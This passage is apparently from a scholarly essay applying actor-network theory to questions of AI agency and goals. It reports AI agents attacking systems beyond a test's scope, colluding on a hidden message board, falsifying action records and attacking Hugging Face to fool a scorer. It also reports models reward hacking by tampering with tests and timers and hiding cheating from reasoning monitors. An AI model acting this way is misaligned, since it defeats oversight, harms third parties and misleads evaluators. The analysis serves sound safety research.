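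In *And say the AI responded?*, Dahlin (2023) followed users instead of builders. She walked through the cancer centre of a teaching hospital with staff who work with the CyberKnife, a robot arm that aims radiation at tumours from many angles. She also questioned engineers and read standards and brochures about the machine. Its manufacturer describes the treatment as autonomous but under human supervision.

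A medical physicist, whom Dahlin calls John, objected when she used the word "autonomous" in an email. "We are the ones doing everything", he told her. But at his screen, he described the system as considering all the available beams and finding the best solution. Sometimes it proposes a plan that would send radiation through an organ he wants to spare. He can't simply correct the plan by hand, so he gives the system an altered copy of the tumour with the difficult part cut away, and it calculates a new plan. He called this teaching the system. When Dahlin asked who had made the plan, he said without hesitation that he had.

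Anna, one of the radiotherapists, said the machine sometimes "wanders off and acts on its own". When it mistakes a scar for a lesion, she drags its live image back over the planned one. John had told Dahlin that the robot never makes mistakes, and he blamed an accident in France on human error in the programming.

Dahlin concludes that autonomy is something people grant and withdraw according to the situation, and she would rather ask about relations than about agency. Her examples suggest a rough pattern. Staff tend to describe the machine as doing things when they explain how to work with it, and to deny that it does anything when they discuss control. John said he wouldn't feel safe if people did not control it. So what staff say about the machine partly reflects who is responsible for the patient, which makes it weaker evidence of what the machine does.

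Some of the radiotherapists' remarks describe what the CyberKnife does, and anyone could check them. It follows a lung tumour as the patient breathes, and for those minutes it acts without anyone steering it, within a plan that people approved. Another radiotherapist, George, said it would carry out the plan without knowing whether a patient was there. If he is right, it pursues at most a match between two sets of images, not the patient's recovery.

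### Studies of language models

Fieldwork inside the teams that train large language models is harder to find. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) explains why. Red teaming means attacking a model on purpose to find out what harmful things it will do. Companies usually do this confidentially, and university projects tend to stay confidential until publication. The researchers therefore interviewed 22 practitioners, several of them students, for 40 to 60 minutes each. They looked for agency in the assumptions that people build into test data, and argued that someone who only watches the work will often miss these. That is a fair point, but interviews can miss a lot too, since Forsythe's engineers left out so much of their work when they described it to her.

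*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) is an ethnography and argues for more such studies. Most earlier research on how people develop language models used surveys, interviews or large collections of online discussions, so little is known about how teams interpret a model's behaviour from day to day or decide how to evaluate it. The ethnographic approach places agency in the decisions a team makes under pressure, including which specialists to listen to.

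Marres and Sormani argue in *Testing AI* (2023) that public demonstrations helped spread the claim that new AI systems have "situational intelligence", and also gave people chances to dispute it. On this view, part of the agency people see in a model comes from how its demonstrations are staged.

### Behaviour that nobody put in

Most of these studies trace how choices become part of a system. That worked well for Jaton because the three researchers wrote the program's features themselves, so they knew what was in it. When a company trains a large neural network, the training process produces the features, and nobody writes them down.

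In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming exercises whose answers contained security flaws and did not mention them. The model began to write insecure code, but it also sometimes recommended dangerous things or said that AI should enslave humans when asked about subjects unrelated to programming. It gave such answers about a fifth of the time on a set of questions the researchers had selected. Another copy, trained on the same flawed code but with requests explaining that it was for a computer security class, did not give such answers.

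A fieldworker sitting with that team would have watched people collect bad code, and nothing she saw would have led her to expect the model to talk about enslaving humans. The model still gave ordinary answers to most of the questions, so the experiment doesn't show that it had a steady goal nobody gave it. It does show that a complete list of the choices people made can be a poor guide to what the system will do.

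A defender of ANT could answer that Latour told researchers to look at accidents, and that a good fieldworker would stay for the evaluation and see the team's surprise. That is right, but to explain the surprise she would need the second copy of the model, or something like it, and she would have to persuade the team to train it. She can use interviews and observation to decide which choices to vary, and then use the experiment to find out whether they mattered.

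### When a model does some of the building

Forsythe, Jaton and Seaver could assume that the builders were people. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which Raj describes in *AI is now building AI*. The scale runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At level 3 AI does large chunks of the work under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of the work at level 4 in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% at level 3 or above. It found no area at level 5, where a system would also have to find the problem and decide what needed doing, as Mint's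 *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains.

Jaton's reviewers would recognise a problem with the index. Anthropic compiled it from Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models to make the ratings, so a Claude model helped to decide when Claude had led. Nobody has a separate set of labels to check the ratings against. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. Forsythe's engineers suggest another problem. People leave much of their work unrecorded, while nearly all of an AI agent's work is recorded, so an index made from documents may overstate the agent's share. The rise since February is harder to explain this way, unless people's recording habits changed a great deal in six months.

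Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had argued earlier in the year that public benchmarks can't show how far AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies, which leaves outsiders dependent on them. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, says that what is known comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics, some of which would not need a model's judgement, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour. It also proposes tracking whether people can still oversee the work as it speeds up.

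Anthropic reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out and blocked roughly one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in the month. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a human reviewer. People also supervise individual tasks, but machines do most of the routine checking. We can infer little about the agents' goals from the number of blocked decisions, because an agent might be blocked for a clumsy command as easily as for persisting with something it had been told to leave alone.

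The next conversation a fieldworker studies about which photographs to leave out may be between an engineer and a model, or between two models. In one respect it will be easier to study than the one in the cafeteria, because there will be a transcript and nobody has to be in the room. But only the company can run the same agent again with one thing changed. Anthropic says it plans to bring in independent evaluators to verify its safety practices and monitor key metrics. How much a sociologist could learn there would depend on whether she could request such reruns.

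## Where do the goals of a tool-using AI system reside?

Rerunning an agent with one thing changed can also help to show where its goals come from. Suppose a secondary school uses an AI agent that reads the list of absences each morning, writes to agencies and books a substitute for every class without a teacher. After two months the bursar notices that it is booking substitutes for days when nobody has yet reported sick, which no one asked it to do. The agent seems to have acquired the aim of never leaving a class without a teacher, whatever the cost, and the bursar wants to know where this aim resides so that she can remove it.

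### What the agent is made of

The school's agent is an assembly of a trained model, a system prompt (standing instructions the model reads before each job), a scaffold, a memory where it keeps notes, and tools such as email and a booking page. It deals with other agents, and people set its tasks and permissions. Any of these could have led to the early bookings.

| Part | How it could lead to early bookings | What the bursar could change |
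|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Training rewarded finished jobs, so the model tends to do more than people ask | Use another model |
| System prompt | One line reads "no class may go uncovered" | Soften the line |
| Scaffold | It calls the model again and again until no gaps remain in the whole term's timetable | Show only today's gaps |
| Memory | A note from February records that the head was furious about an empty classroom | Delete the note |
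| Tools | The booking page shows who is free but not what they cost | Display the price |
| Other agents | An agency's own AI agent offers a discount for booking ahead | Deal with the agency by phone |
| People | The deputy head raised the spending limit and approves bookings unread | Restore the limit |

Several of these explanations involve nothing we would normally call a goal. The scaffold's loop is a few lines of ordinary software, but it would make almost any model look persistent. The early bookings may also happen only when two parts are combined, such as the strict line in the prompt and the loop. The bursar could then inspect each part separately and find nothing wrong.

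Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, describe assemblies of this kind, in which a person supplies the task, clarifies it and approves certain steps. Building on Kenton and colleagues' causal definition of an agent, they say such a system has autonomy in means. It works out how to reach an objective and adapts when its actions stop having the expected effects, but it doesn't generate the objective. This fits the school's agent if booking early is only a means of covering classes. The bursar could check by hiring two permanent substitutes, so that every class is covered anyway, and seeing whether the agent stops booking ahead. If it carries on, booking ahead has become something closer to an end.

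Miehling and colleagues count the person who sets the task as part of the system. That is sensible for an engineer, but it makes the claim about misaligned goals hard to state. If the deputy head is part of the system, a goal he typed in is already one of the system's goals. To ask whether an AI system pursues goals nobody gave it, we have to treat people as outside the system.

### Four places to look

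If goals lie in the model's trained dispositions, the school's model will keep overdoing things in any other scaffold. If they lie in the prompt and scaffold, any capable model the school installs will start booking early too.

A goal could also belong to the whole arrangement. The best-developed account of this is *Group Agency* (2011), by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, which argues that a company or a court can be an agent in its own right. On their view, an agent represents how things are, has motivations about how things should be, and can act on both. A group qualifies if its members are organised so that it does all this with reasonable consistency.

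They also had to show that the group's views are not just its members' views added together. Suppose three AI agents decide by majority vote whether to install a software update, and all three agree they should install it only if it fixes the fault and is safe.

| | Does it fix the fault? | Is it safe? | Install it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
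| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent is consistent, but the majority's three answers contradict one another. List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can guarantee consistent results if it treats all members alike and all questions alike and accepts any consistent set of opinions. To act as one, the three agents have to give up at least one of these conditions, for example by voting only on the first two questions and letting the answers settle the last. The group then judges that it should install the update, and does so, although two of its three members still think it shouldn't.

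This account is stricter than ANT, under which any association can be an actor. An airline would qualify as a group agent, but a driver and a speed bump would not, because nothing in their relation keeps a judgement consistent over time. The account also suggests a way to detect a group's goal. A company keeps its aims as its staff change, so a goal that belongs to a group of AI agents should persist when individual agents are replaced.

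Finally, the goal may lie in the observer's interpretation. On Dennett's view, "it wants every class covered" describes a pattern that helps us predict the agent, and there is no further fact about where the goal is located. The bursar can accept this and still investigate. If she and the deputy head describe the agent's goal differently, an experiment can decide between their descriptions if they predict different bookings, but not if they predict the same ones.

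### Changing one part

The experiment is to replace one part, keep the rest and count how often the behaviour occurs. Let B(m, s) be the share of days on which the agent books early with model m in surroundings s. The difference the model makes is then

B(m₁, s) − B(m₂, s),

and the difference the surroundings make is

B(m, s₁) − B(m, s₂).

Suppose, with invented figures, that the present model books early on 40% of days when the strict line is in the prompt and on 4% when it isn't, while a rival model does so on 5% and 3%. Switching to the rival then lowers the rate by 35 percentage points with the line and by 1 point without it, so the share of the behaviour due to the model depends on the prompt. The bursar doesn't need to know that share to see that either removing the line or switching models would mostly solve her problem.

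A change can also stop the behaviour while leaving the goal intact. If the bursar removes the booking page, the early bookings will end, but the agent may start asking the agencies to hold teachers in reserve. She has to look for attempts as well as successes, and to measure what a system can do separately from what it tends to do.

### The same model in two harnesses

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, a foundation that devises tests for AI, gives an unusually clear example of changing the harness while keeping the model the same. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, all of which people can solve. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% with a harness that uses features OpenAI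 designed. That harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long histories.

The two headline scores also used different reasoning efforts. The model ran at maximum effort for the 62.7% and at a lower setting, "high", for the 99.9%. The gap remains at equal effort, with scores of 62.7% against 98.6% at maximum and 54.8% against 99.9% at high. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra still scored 96.7% in the harness with OpenAI's features.

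That result led TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* to credit the harness. But Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8% in the standard harness, so changing the model there raised the score by about 55 points. OpenAI had already given Sol the same two kinds of help, retained reasoning and condensed histories, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). If the tripling applies to the 7.8%, Sol would reach about 23%, still well below Astra's score in the standard harness. Astra's 99.9% therefore needed both the model and the harness.

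These scores measure capability. The designers of each game fixed what counts as winning, and the model had to discover it. Astra was presumably trying to win in both harnesses, and the harness affected how often it succeeded. The result still matters for goals, because pursuing an aim over many steps requires keeping track of it. A model that loses its plan between steps may seem to have no steady aim, so someone who gives it a better memory may seem to have given it that aim.

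### Different models, perhaps in the same setting

In the same month, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published figures on how often models completed attacks on software outside the scope of a simulated security test. Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

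If the setting was the same, the difference is due to the model. AISI presents the comparison as the result of one new evaluation, so the models probably shared a setting. Help Net Security reports that Astra ran without its cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block such activity, but not whether the older models also ran without theirs, or whether all three had the same scaffold and budget. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that Astra proposed the attack after the testers had given it a summary of earlier failed attempts. That condition would also have to match.

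Even if the models had started under identical conditions, their situations would have diverged. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, so they never received the reply. Once agents act on their environment, it responds differently to each one, and an experimenter can hold only the rules constant. AISI could test how much the reply contributed to Astra's behaviour by changing it to a refusal.

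AISI reworded the prompt to limit the test explicitly to a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets, Help Net Security reports. So unclear wording was not the whole cause. Astra may also have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation, a possibility AISI considers the main limitation of its results.

Skill is another possible explanation, because completing an attack takes ability as well as inclination. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra took over a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. The testers had assigned this task, so the result measures capability. Given this gap, Sol may have started attacks that it could not finish. Some of the difference between 29.2% and 6.3% is probably due to skill, and counting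 attempts would measure tendency better.

Other comparisons give different answers about how much the model matters. The Decoder reports an AISI study in which all five models tested cheated on hacking exercises, at rates from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The highest rate is less than twice the lowest, which suggests that something common to all the models, or to the exercises, matters more than the choice of model. But UK AISI ran one exercise 122 times with several models and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. People contributed to that incident too. They told the agents which networks they could attack but not how they could use the open internet, and OpenAI notes that AISI regards this omission as a possible cause.

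The comparison between Astra and Sol can reverse. OpenAI says that in its own evaluations Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the software security company Socket, reports that in one simulation of 54,218 tasks Astra had 34 serious flags and Sol had 73, although Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials. OpenAI has an interest in the result, but it and AISI may both be right about their own tests. Astra could behave better in most office tasks and worse when a security test is going badly. In that case each model has dispositions that appear in some settings and not in others, rather than a fixed amount of bad intent, just as a person may be careful with money but drive recklessly.

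### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where people share machine-learning models and data, disclosed that autonomous AI agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had come from one of its evaluations. Its report on the incident drew partly on an investigation by three outsiders to whom it had given access for six days: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They published their account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, on 26 August 2026.

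On 7 July OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each exercise an agent has to obtain a secret string, called the flag, by using a particular flaw in a program. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. But ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its programs can't be broken in the intended way, and agents with impossible exercises began looking for ways to cheat. In the process some discovered that other agents were running alongside them, and they started leaving one another messages. About 1,200 agents used this unsanctioned message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them went on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face.

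Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any exercise. They had also read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool this scorer. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI was not using one, and an agent that simply submitted its flag would have received full marks. The effort to fool the scorer led to the attack, because the agents hoped that Hugging Face held records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues infer that this was a stronger motive than stealing solutions.

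The inference rests largely on the agents' written reasoning, but there is some reason to trust what they wrote. The agents worked hard to falsify the records of their actions but showed little interest in falsifying their reasoning, so they probably did not write it to mislead anyone. The conduct of one agent, which had coordinated much of the work on fooling the scorer, also fits the inference. It hoped that Hugging Face's machines might also be running the exercises. After other agents looked and found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, which an agent trying to damage Hugging Face would have had no reason to do.

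A weakness of the investigation is that Wijk and colleagues gave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. There were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they warn that their picture of the agents' motives may be too charitable. They could not question the main model, an internal research model that OpenAI said it had never intended to release, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account.

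### Whose goal was it?

The goal of passing came from the evaluation, which gave each agent an exercise and told it that it would fail if it used any flaw other than the assigned one. The exercises also explain why cheating looked attractive, since many agents had no honest way to succeed. But the evaluation does not explain why the agents cheated instead of reporting that the exercise was impossible.

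About 95% of the agents involved were copies of the internal research model, which Wijk and colleagues call highly persistent, and about 5% were copies of Sol. We can't infer a difference between the models from these shares without knowing how many agents of each kind OpenAI started. The history of the message boards is better evidence of where the tendency to communicate resides. OpenAI said at a security conference that its agents had used such boards in training since May. On 6 July it replaced the system that agents had been using to leave messages, which by its account erased everything on it. The new runs began the next evening, and within a day agents were communicating again. A few hours later, an agent that did not know about this communication set up the board that became the main one. Since the behaviour returned among new agents after the group's messages had been erased, the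 tendency was not stored in them.

The group still had a large influence on what the agents did. No agent began with the idea of attacking Hugging Face. The proposal came up on the board, and once one agent had shown that the attack was possible, more than 90% of the 533 agents active there quickly joined in, although their reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own exercises to get information for the others. Recruiters looked for agents that were about to run out of budget and pressed them to volunteer, a request that an agent interested only in its own score would have refused.

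It is doubtful that this made the board a group agent in List and Pettit's sense. The board had roles, and signals for holding or vetoing work. It also survived at least one change of membership, when its founding agent handed its notes to a newcomer with the same exercise and a much larger budget. But the newcomer would probably have wanted to cheat anyway. The coordination sometimes broke down into conflicts, and the attack lost momentum after many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment on 12 July. Since every member already had the same aim, a group goal does little to explain why they wanted to cheat, though it helps more in explaining why they did so by attacking Hugging Face.

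Agents can also act together in a way that none of them aims at alone. Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) let pricing programs compete in a simulated market, each learning only to raise its own profit. The programs came to charge more than competitive prices without communicating. When the researchers forced one to cut its price, the other did too, and both then gradually returned to the high level. The pair restored the price much as a thermostat restores a temperature, so it makes some sense to say that high prices were a goal of the pair. But each program had also learned to punish price cuts, and replacing one with a program that always undercuts would end the high prices.

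Someone could test the explanations of the Hugging Face attack in a closed simulation. The simplest change would be to tell the agents truthfully that the scorer checks only the flag. If Wijk and colleagues are right about the motive, the agents would submit the flags they had worked out and have no reason to attack Hugging Face. They would still be cheating, so the tendency to cheat would remain without the goal of attacking Hugging Face. Giving them only solvable exercises would test the tendency itself. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new evaluation based on the incident, which makes it possible to test a different model in a similar situation. The Decoder reports that METR also wants to know whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour. One OpenAI researcher said that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they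 took orders from strangers on a message board.

In ANT's terms, the ExploitGym paper was an important actant, because without its description of a scorer that reads transcripts, the agents would have had much less reason to attack anything. The paper would not count as an agent under AI definitions, since it does not adapt, and an account that mentioned only the models would leave it out.

The incident is the strongest support described so far for the claim about misaligned goals. Nobody asked the agents to fool a scorer, and they kept trying for days, using many methods despite many failures. But fooling the scorer was a means to a goal they had been given, and activity on the board dropped off when the runs ended. The incident does not show that the models would carry such an aim from one job to another.

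### ANT applied to criminal machines

Before the incident, Campedelli (2025) argued in *A Criminology of Machines* that criminologists should prepare for crimes that arise when AI agents interact. Criminologists have mostly treated AI as a research tool or as something criminals use. Campedelli takes up Woolgar's call for a sociology of machines and uses ANT's ideas of symmetry, mediation and translation to treat a crime as a possible product of the whole network, not only of someone's intent.

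He distinguishes two ways interacting agents might come to break the law. In malicious alignment, people build the agents to commit crimes, and the agents do so. In unplanned emergence, harm arises from the interaction even though nobody designed the agents to cause it. His examples of unplanned emergence include pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices high in the German petrol market.

The Hugging Face incident shows that this division is useful but incomplete. Nobody at OpenAI wanted the attack, so it belongs with unplanned emergence. But Campedelli presents emergence mainly as a case where only the collective goes wrong and each agent may be well behaved. At OpenAI, many agents were already trying to cheat before they had contact with any others, and the board made their cheating more ambitious. To see both problems, a regulator would have had to test the agents individually and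 also examine how they interacted.

The argument for calling AI agents social actors also depends less on ANT than Campedelli suggests. He adopts a philosophical view that something has agency to the extent that it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable, and adds that agency has computational, social and legal sides. His social side, the capacity to produce effects and alter relationships, is close to ANT's own criterion. But much simpler software already meets that criterion. Campedelli cites a 2015 study that used ANT to describe botnets, networks of infected computers under one person's control, as criminal actor-networks. ANT therefore can't show that generative AI has brought something new into society. Today's agents stand apart because of the computational side, the capacity to plan and decide without continuous instruction, which is not an idea that comes from ANT.

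Campedelli does not claim that AI agents have mental states, and he warns that theories of how people learn crime from their associates assume agency and intentionality that machines may lack. These theories are still appealing because agents on the message board picked up methods and justifications from one another. Only an experiment could show whether reading the board made an agent more inclined to cheat or just taught it how.

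His least convincing claim is that machine-to-machine interaction is a new type of interaction that involves no biological entity. An ANT researcher would not accept this. Even at the height of the attack on Hugging Face, the agents were still linked to the people who had written impossible exercises, those who had launched tens of thousands of agents at once with budgets that lasted for days, and those who had described a scorer in a paper. On 5 July, two days before the runs began, OpenAI was already investigating agents' activity on its internal system, and on 7 July someone approved a restart.

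## Is reward hacking a failure of the designers' script?

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to fool a scorer, the sort of conduct AI researchers call reward hacking. It means scoring well on the measure of a task without doing what the measure stands for. A model asked to speed up a program, for example, may tamper with the clock that times it. Actor-network theorists had already studied something similar in people, who got round electricity meters, locks and door-closers until designers found a way to stop them. Some reward hacking fits the theorists' account very well.

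### The user a designer has in mind

Akrich's main example is a solar lighting kit, which she followed from France to Africa for a chapter of *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (1992), edited by Wiebe Bijker and John Law. A French government agency wanted to promote new sources of energy, provide lighting in poorer countries and create a market for French makers of solar cells. The kit had a panel, a battery and a lamp, and it looked simple in Paris, but Akrich found that people in Africa could hardly use it. The wires came in fixed lengths with nonstandard plugs, so the kit didn't suit every room. Markets outside the capital sold neither the right tubes nor the watertight batteries. The contractor forbade owners to call a local electrician, and the only switch was on the lamp, usually out of reach.

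The designers used unusual plugs and sealed batteries to keep people from interfering with the kit, and they left out a separate switch because it would have given people a way in. They kept the wires short to avoid losing power. The designers' clients were the agency and the governments that would receive the gift, and they wanted a kit that worked under all circumstances. Akrich writes that the result "would tolerate only a docile user".

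Akrich calls building such assumptions into an object "inscription" and the result a "script". Like a film script, it sets out the characters, the space they act in and what they should do, but the people who receive the object may refuse their roles. In a glossary for the same book, Akrich and Latour use "subscription" for going along with the script and "de-inscription" for departing from it.

Solar kits in French Polynesia had a regulator that cut off the current when the battery ran low. This protected the battery, but users could not easily see how much charge was left, and they telephoned the electrician whenever the television went dark in the evening. He grew tired of the calls and wired a fuse around the regulator, so that users could restore the current themselves without calling him before morning.

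Akrich's closest parallel to reward hacking comes from Ivory Coast, where the electricity company billed people by meter. Tapping one type of meter, known as "Russian", would stop it, so the household could use electricity for free. But the company also compared the energy it sent to each district with the energy it billed there. In Abobo, a suburb of Abidjan with 66,854 subscribers, the ratio of billed to sent energy fell from 0.93 to 0.87 in a year, which could mean illicit connections, corrupt employees or trafficking in meters. Stopping a meter didn't change the company's figure for the energy it had sent. AI developers use the same idea when they hide some of their tests from the model.

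### Doors that people wedge open

In *Where Are the Missing Masses?* (1992), Latour starts from a notice on a door in Paris: "The Groom Is On Strike, For God's Sake, Keep The Door Closed." The groom was an automatic door-closer that had broken down. Latour compares ways of keeping a door closed. Visitors forget to close it, and a porter may fall asleep or wander off. A strong spring is always there, but it slams the door in the face of anyone who doesn't know about it. A hydraulic piston closes the door gently, but it takes its energy from the person who pushes, so Latour's little nephews and his grandmother couldn't get in unaided. Salesmen hold such doors open with a foot.

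A program of action is what someone wants people or things to do, such as keep the door closed. An antiprogram is an action that works against it, such as the salesman putting his foot in the door. Latour thinks we understand a device only when we know which antiprograms its designers were trying to defeat. He writes that looking at the mechanism alone is like watching half the court during a tennis game.

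He also thinks that designers never finish this work, and his best example is a key from Berlin. Tenants there forgot to lock the door of their building behind them, so locksmiths made a key with two identical ends. After unlocking the door, a tenant can get the key back only by pushing it through the lock and turning it again on the other side, which extends the bolt. But a tenant can also turn the key while the door is still open. He gets his key back, and the bolt now sticks out and stops the door from closing. The locksmiths had used an extended bolt as their measure of a locked door, and this tenant has met that measure while leaving the building open.

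### The hotel key in Latour's notation

In *Technology is Society Made Durable*, Latour (1991) diagrams such contests, using the example of a hotel manager who wants guests to leave their room keys at the front desk when they go out. He asks them to, and some do. He puts up a sign, and a few more comply. Finally he attaches a heavy metal weight to each key, and almost everyone is glad to hand it in because it is awkward to carry in a pocket or handbag.

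| Version | What the manager has joined together | Guests who still take the key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | His wish AND the key | Nearly all |
| 2 | AND a spoken request | Most |
| 3 | AND a written sign | Fewer |
| 4 | AND a metal weight | A few |

Latour gives no numbers, so the last column is approximate. Reading across a row shows what the manager has joined to his wish, which Latour calls association and marks with AND. Reading down shows substitution, marked with OR, as the wish takes the form of a sentence, then a printed sign, then a lump of metal. The boundary between program and antiprogram moves as guests change sides. According to Latour, the manager can't win over more guests without moving down, which takes money and effort and also changes what he is asking for. Guests in the last row leave their keys to get rid of an awkward object, not to obey a request.

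The manager also has to maintain everything he added earlier. Latour imagines him dropping the requests and signs and relying on the metal weight alone. Guests then carry the key and weight around the city, and nobody knows what he wants. The last row is not final either. If a guest breaks the ring that joins the key to the weight, the manager will need a soldered ring, which Latour calls an anti-anti-program. He could also post guards to search people at every exit, but he would probably lose his guests.

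### The same diagram for a coding model

Suppose developers are training a model to repair faulty programs. They can't read every repair, so they score each one by running tests on it.

| Version | The developers' program | The model's antiprogram |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The request "fix this" AND tests that the model can read | Write the expected answers into the program |
| 2 | AND further tests that it can't read | Make the program quit early with the signal that means success |
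| 3 | AND a checker that counts the tests passed | Return an object that counts as equal to whatever the test compares it with |
| 4 | AND a second model that reads the first one's reasoning and marks down planned cheating | Cheat without mentioning it in the reasoning |

Researchers have observed all of these antiprograms, but in separate experiments, so no single model went through every step in the table. The early exit and the silent cheating both come from OpenAI's training. Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues (2025) reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that a model in training had learned to quit before the tests ran. A second model caught far more of this cheating when it read the first model's reasoning than when it saw only its actions. But when the researchers lowered the first model's score for cheating caught this way,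 it learned to leave its intentions out of its reasoning and kept cheating.

The request also changes from row to row here. "Fix this program" becomes "pass these tests", and by the last row it is closer to "pass these tests without alarming the monitor", which no customer would ask for. This kind of change doesn't matter to the hotel manager, because a guest who leaves the weight at the desk has also returned the key. But the developers need a working program, and passing the tests is only evidence that they have one.

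### Three different faults

The diagram has one column for everything that works against the program, and this hides who or what went wrong.

Sometimes the designers inscribed the wrong thing. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, crashing and catching fire. It averaged about 20% more points than human players without finishing the race. In Akrich and Latour's terms, the program subscribed to the script, but the designers had rewarded points when they wanted it to win. Better scoring would have fixed this. The impossible exercises in OpenAI's hacking evaluation were the same kind of fault.

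People may also depart from the script, as the Polynesian electrician did. In 2023 a visitor to a Californian car dealer's website told its chatbot to agree with anything a customer said, then got it to accept an offer of one dollar for a new car. The visitor found the antiprogram, and the chatbot was in the position of the door-closer blocked by a foot.

A trained system can also find the antiprogram on its own, as the coding model does. Akrich and Latour's glossary allows for this, since both humans and nonhumans can depart from a script. But they use the same word for a jammed door-closer and a model that rewrites the clock timing its work, even though a door-closer won't try something else after a repair, as the model might.

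Researchers can tell a bad script from a model that looks for ways around a script by leaving the fault in place and varying everything else. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) did this in *ImpossibleBench* by altering the tests in ordinary coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. An honest model must fail such a task, so the pass rate directly measures cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one set of tasks. On another it passed 54% of the time, but only 9% once the researchers gave it a way to stop and report that the task was faulty.

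The drop from 54% to 9% suggests that the script caused much of the cheating. The designers had written roles for a model that succeeds and a model that fails, but none for a model that finds a mistake in the test. The remaining 9% is harder to blame on the designers, since the model cheated even though it could then report the problem.

### How often models cheat, and whether they know

METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of its runs on one set of research tasks and in fewer than 1% on another. METR's main explanation was that o3 could see the scoring code in the first set. In one run, o3 was asked to speed up a calculation. Instead, its program found and returned the correct answer, which the scoring software had already computed and left in the computer's memory. It also interfered with the timing.

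The researchers then asked o3 ten times whether this was what the user had intended, and each time it answered that it was not. So o3 hadn't simply misread the request, although its later answers don't prove that it considered the user's intent while working. Models have improved a great deal since then, but UK AISI found in 2026 that all five models in its study still cheated on hacking exercises.

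Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR put the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating.

The way the choice matters is easy to see in a small case. Say a model makes ten attempts at a task, and four succeed honestly, three succeed by cheating and three fail. Its success rate is

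- 4/10, or 40%, if cheating counts as failure,
- 4/7, or 57%, if we leave the cheating out,
- 7/10, or 70%, if cheating counts as success.

Counting the cheats as failures gives a success rate of 40%, which puts the task beyond the model's time horizon. This probably understates what the model could do, since it might have managed some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives 57%, which puts the task within the time horizon but certainly overstates what the model could do. A hotel would have the same trouble counting its lost keys if some guests left the weight at the desk and kept the key.

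The true figure is therefore very uncertain. METR had already warned in May that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the two larger numbers mainly show how much the estimate depends on the counting rule.

### Does the habit spread?

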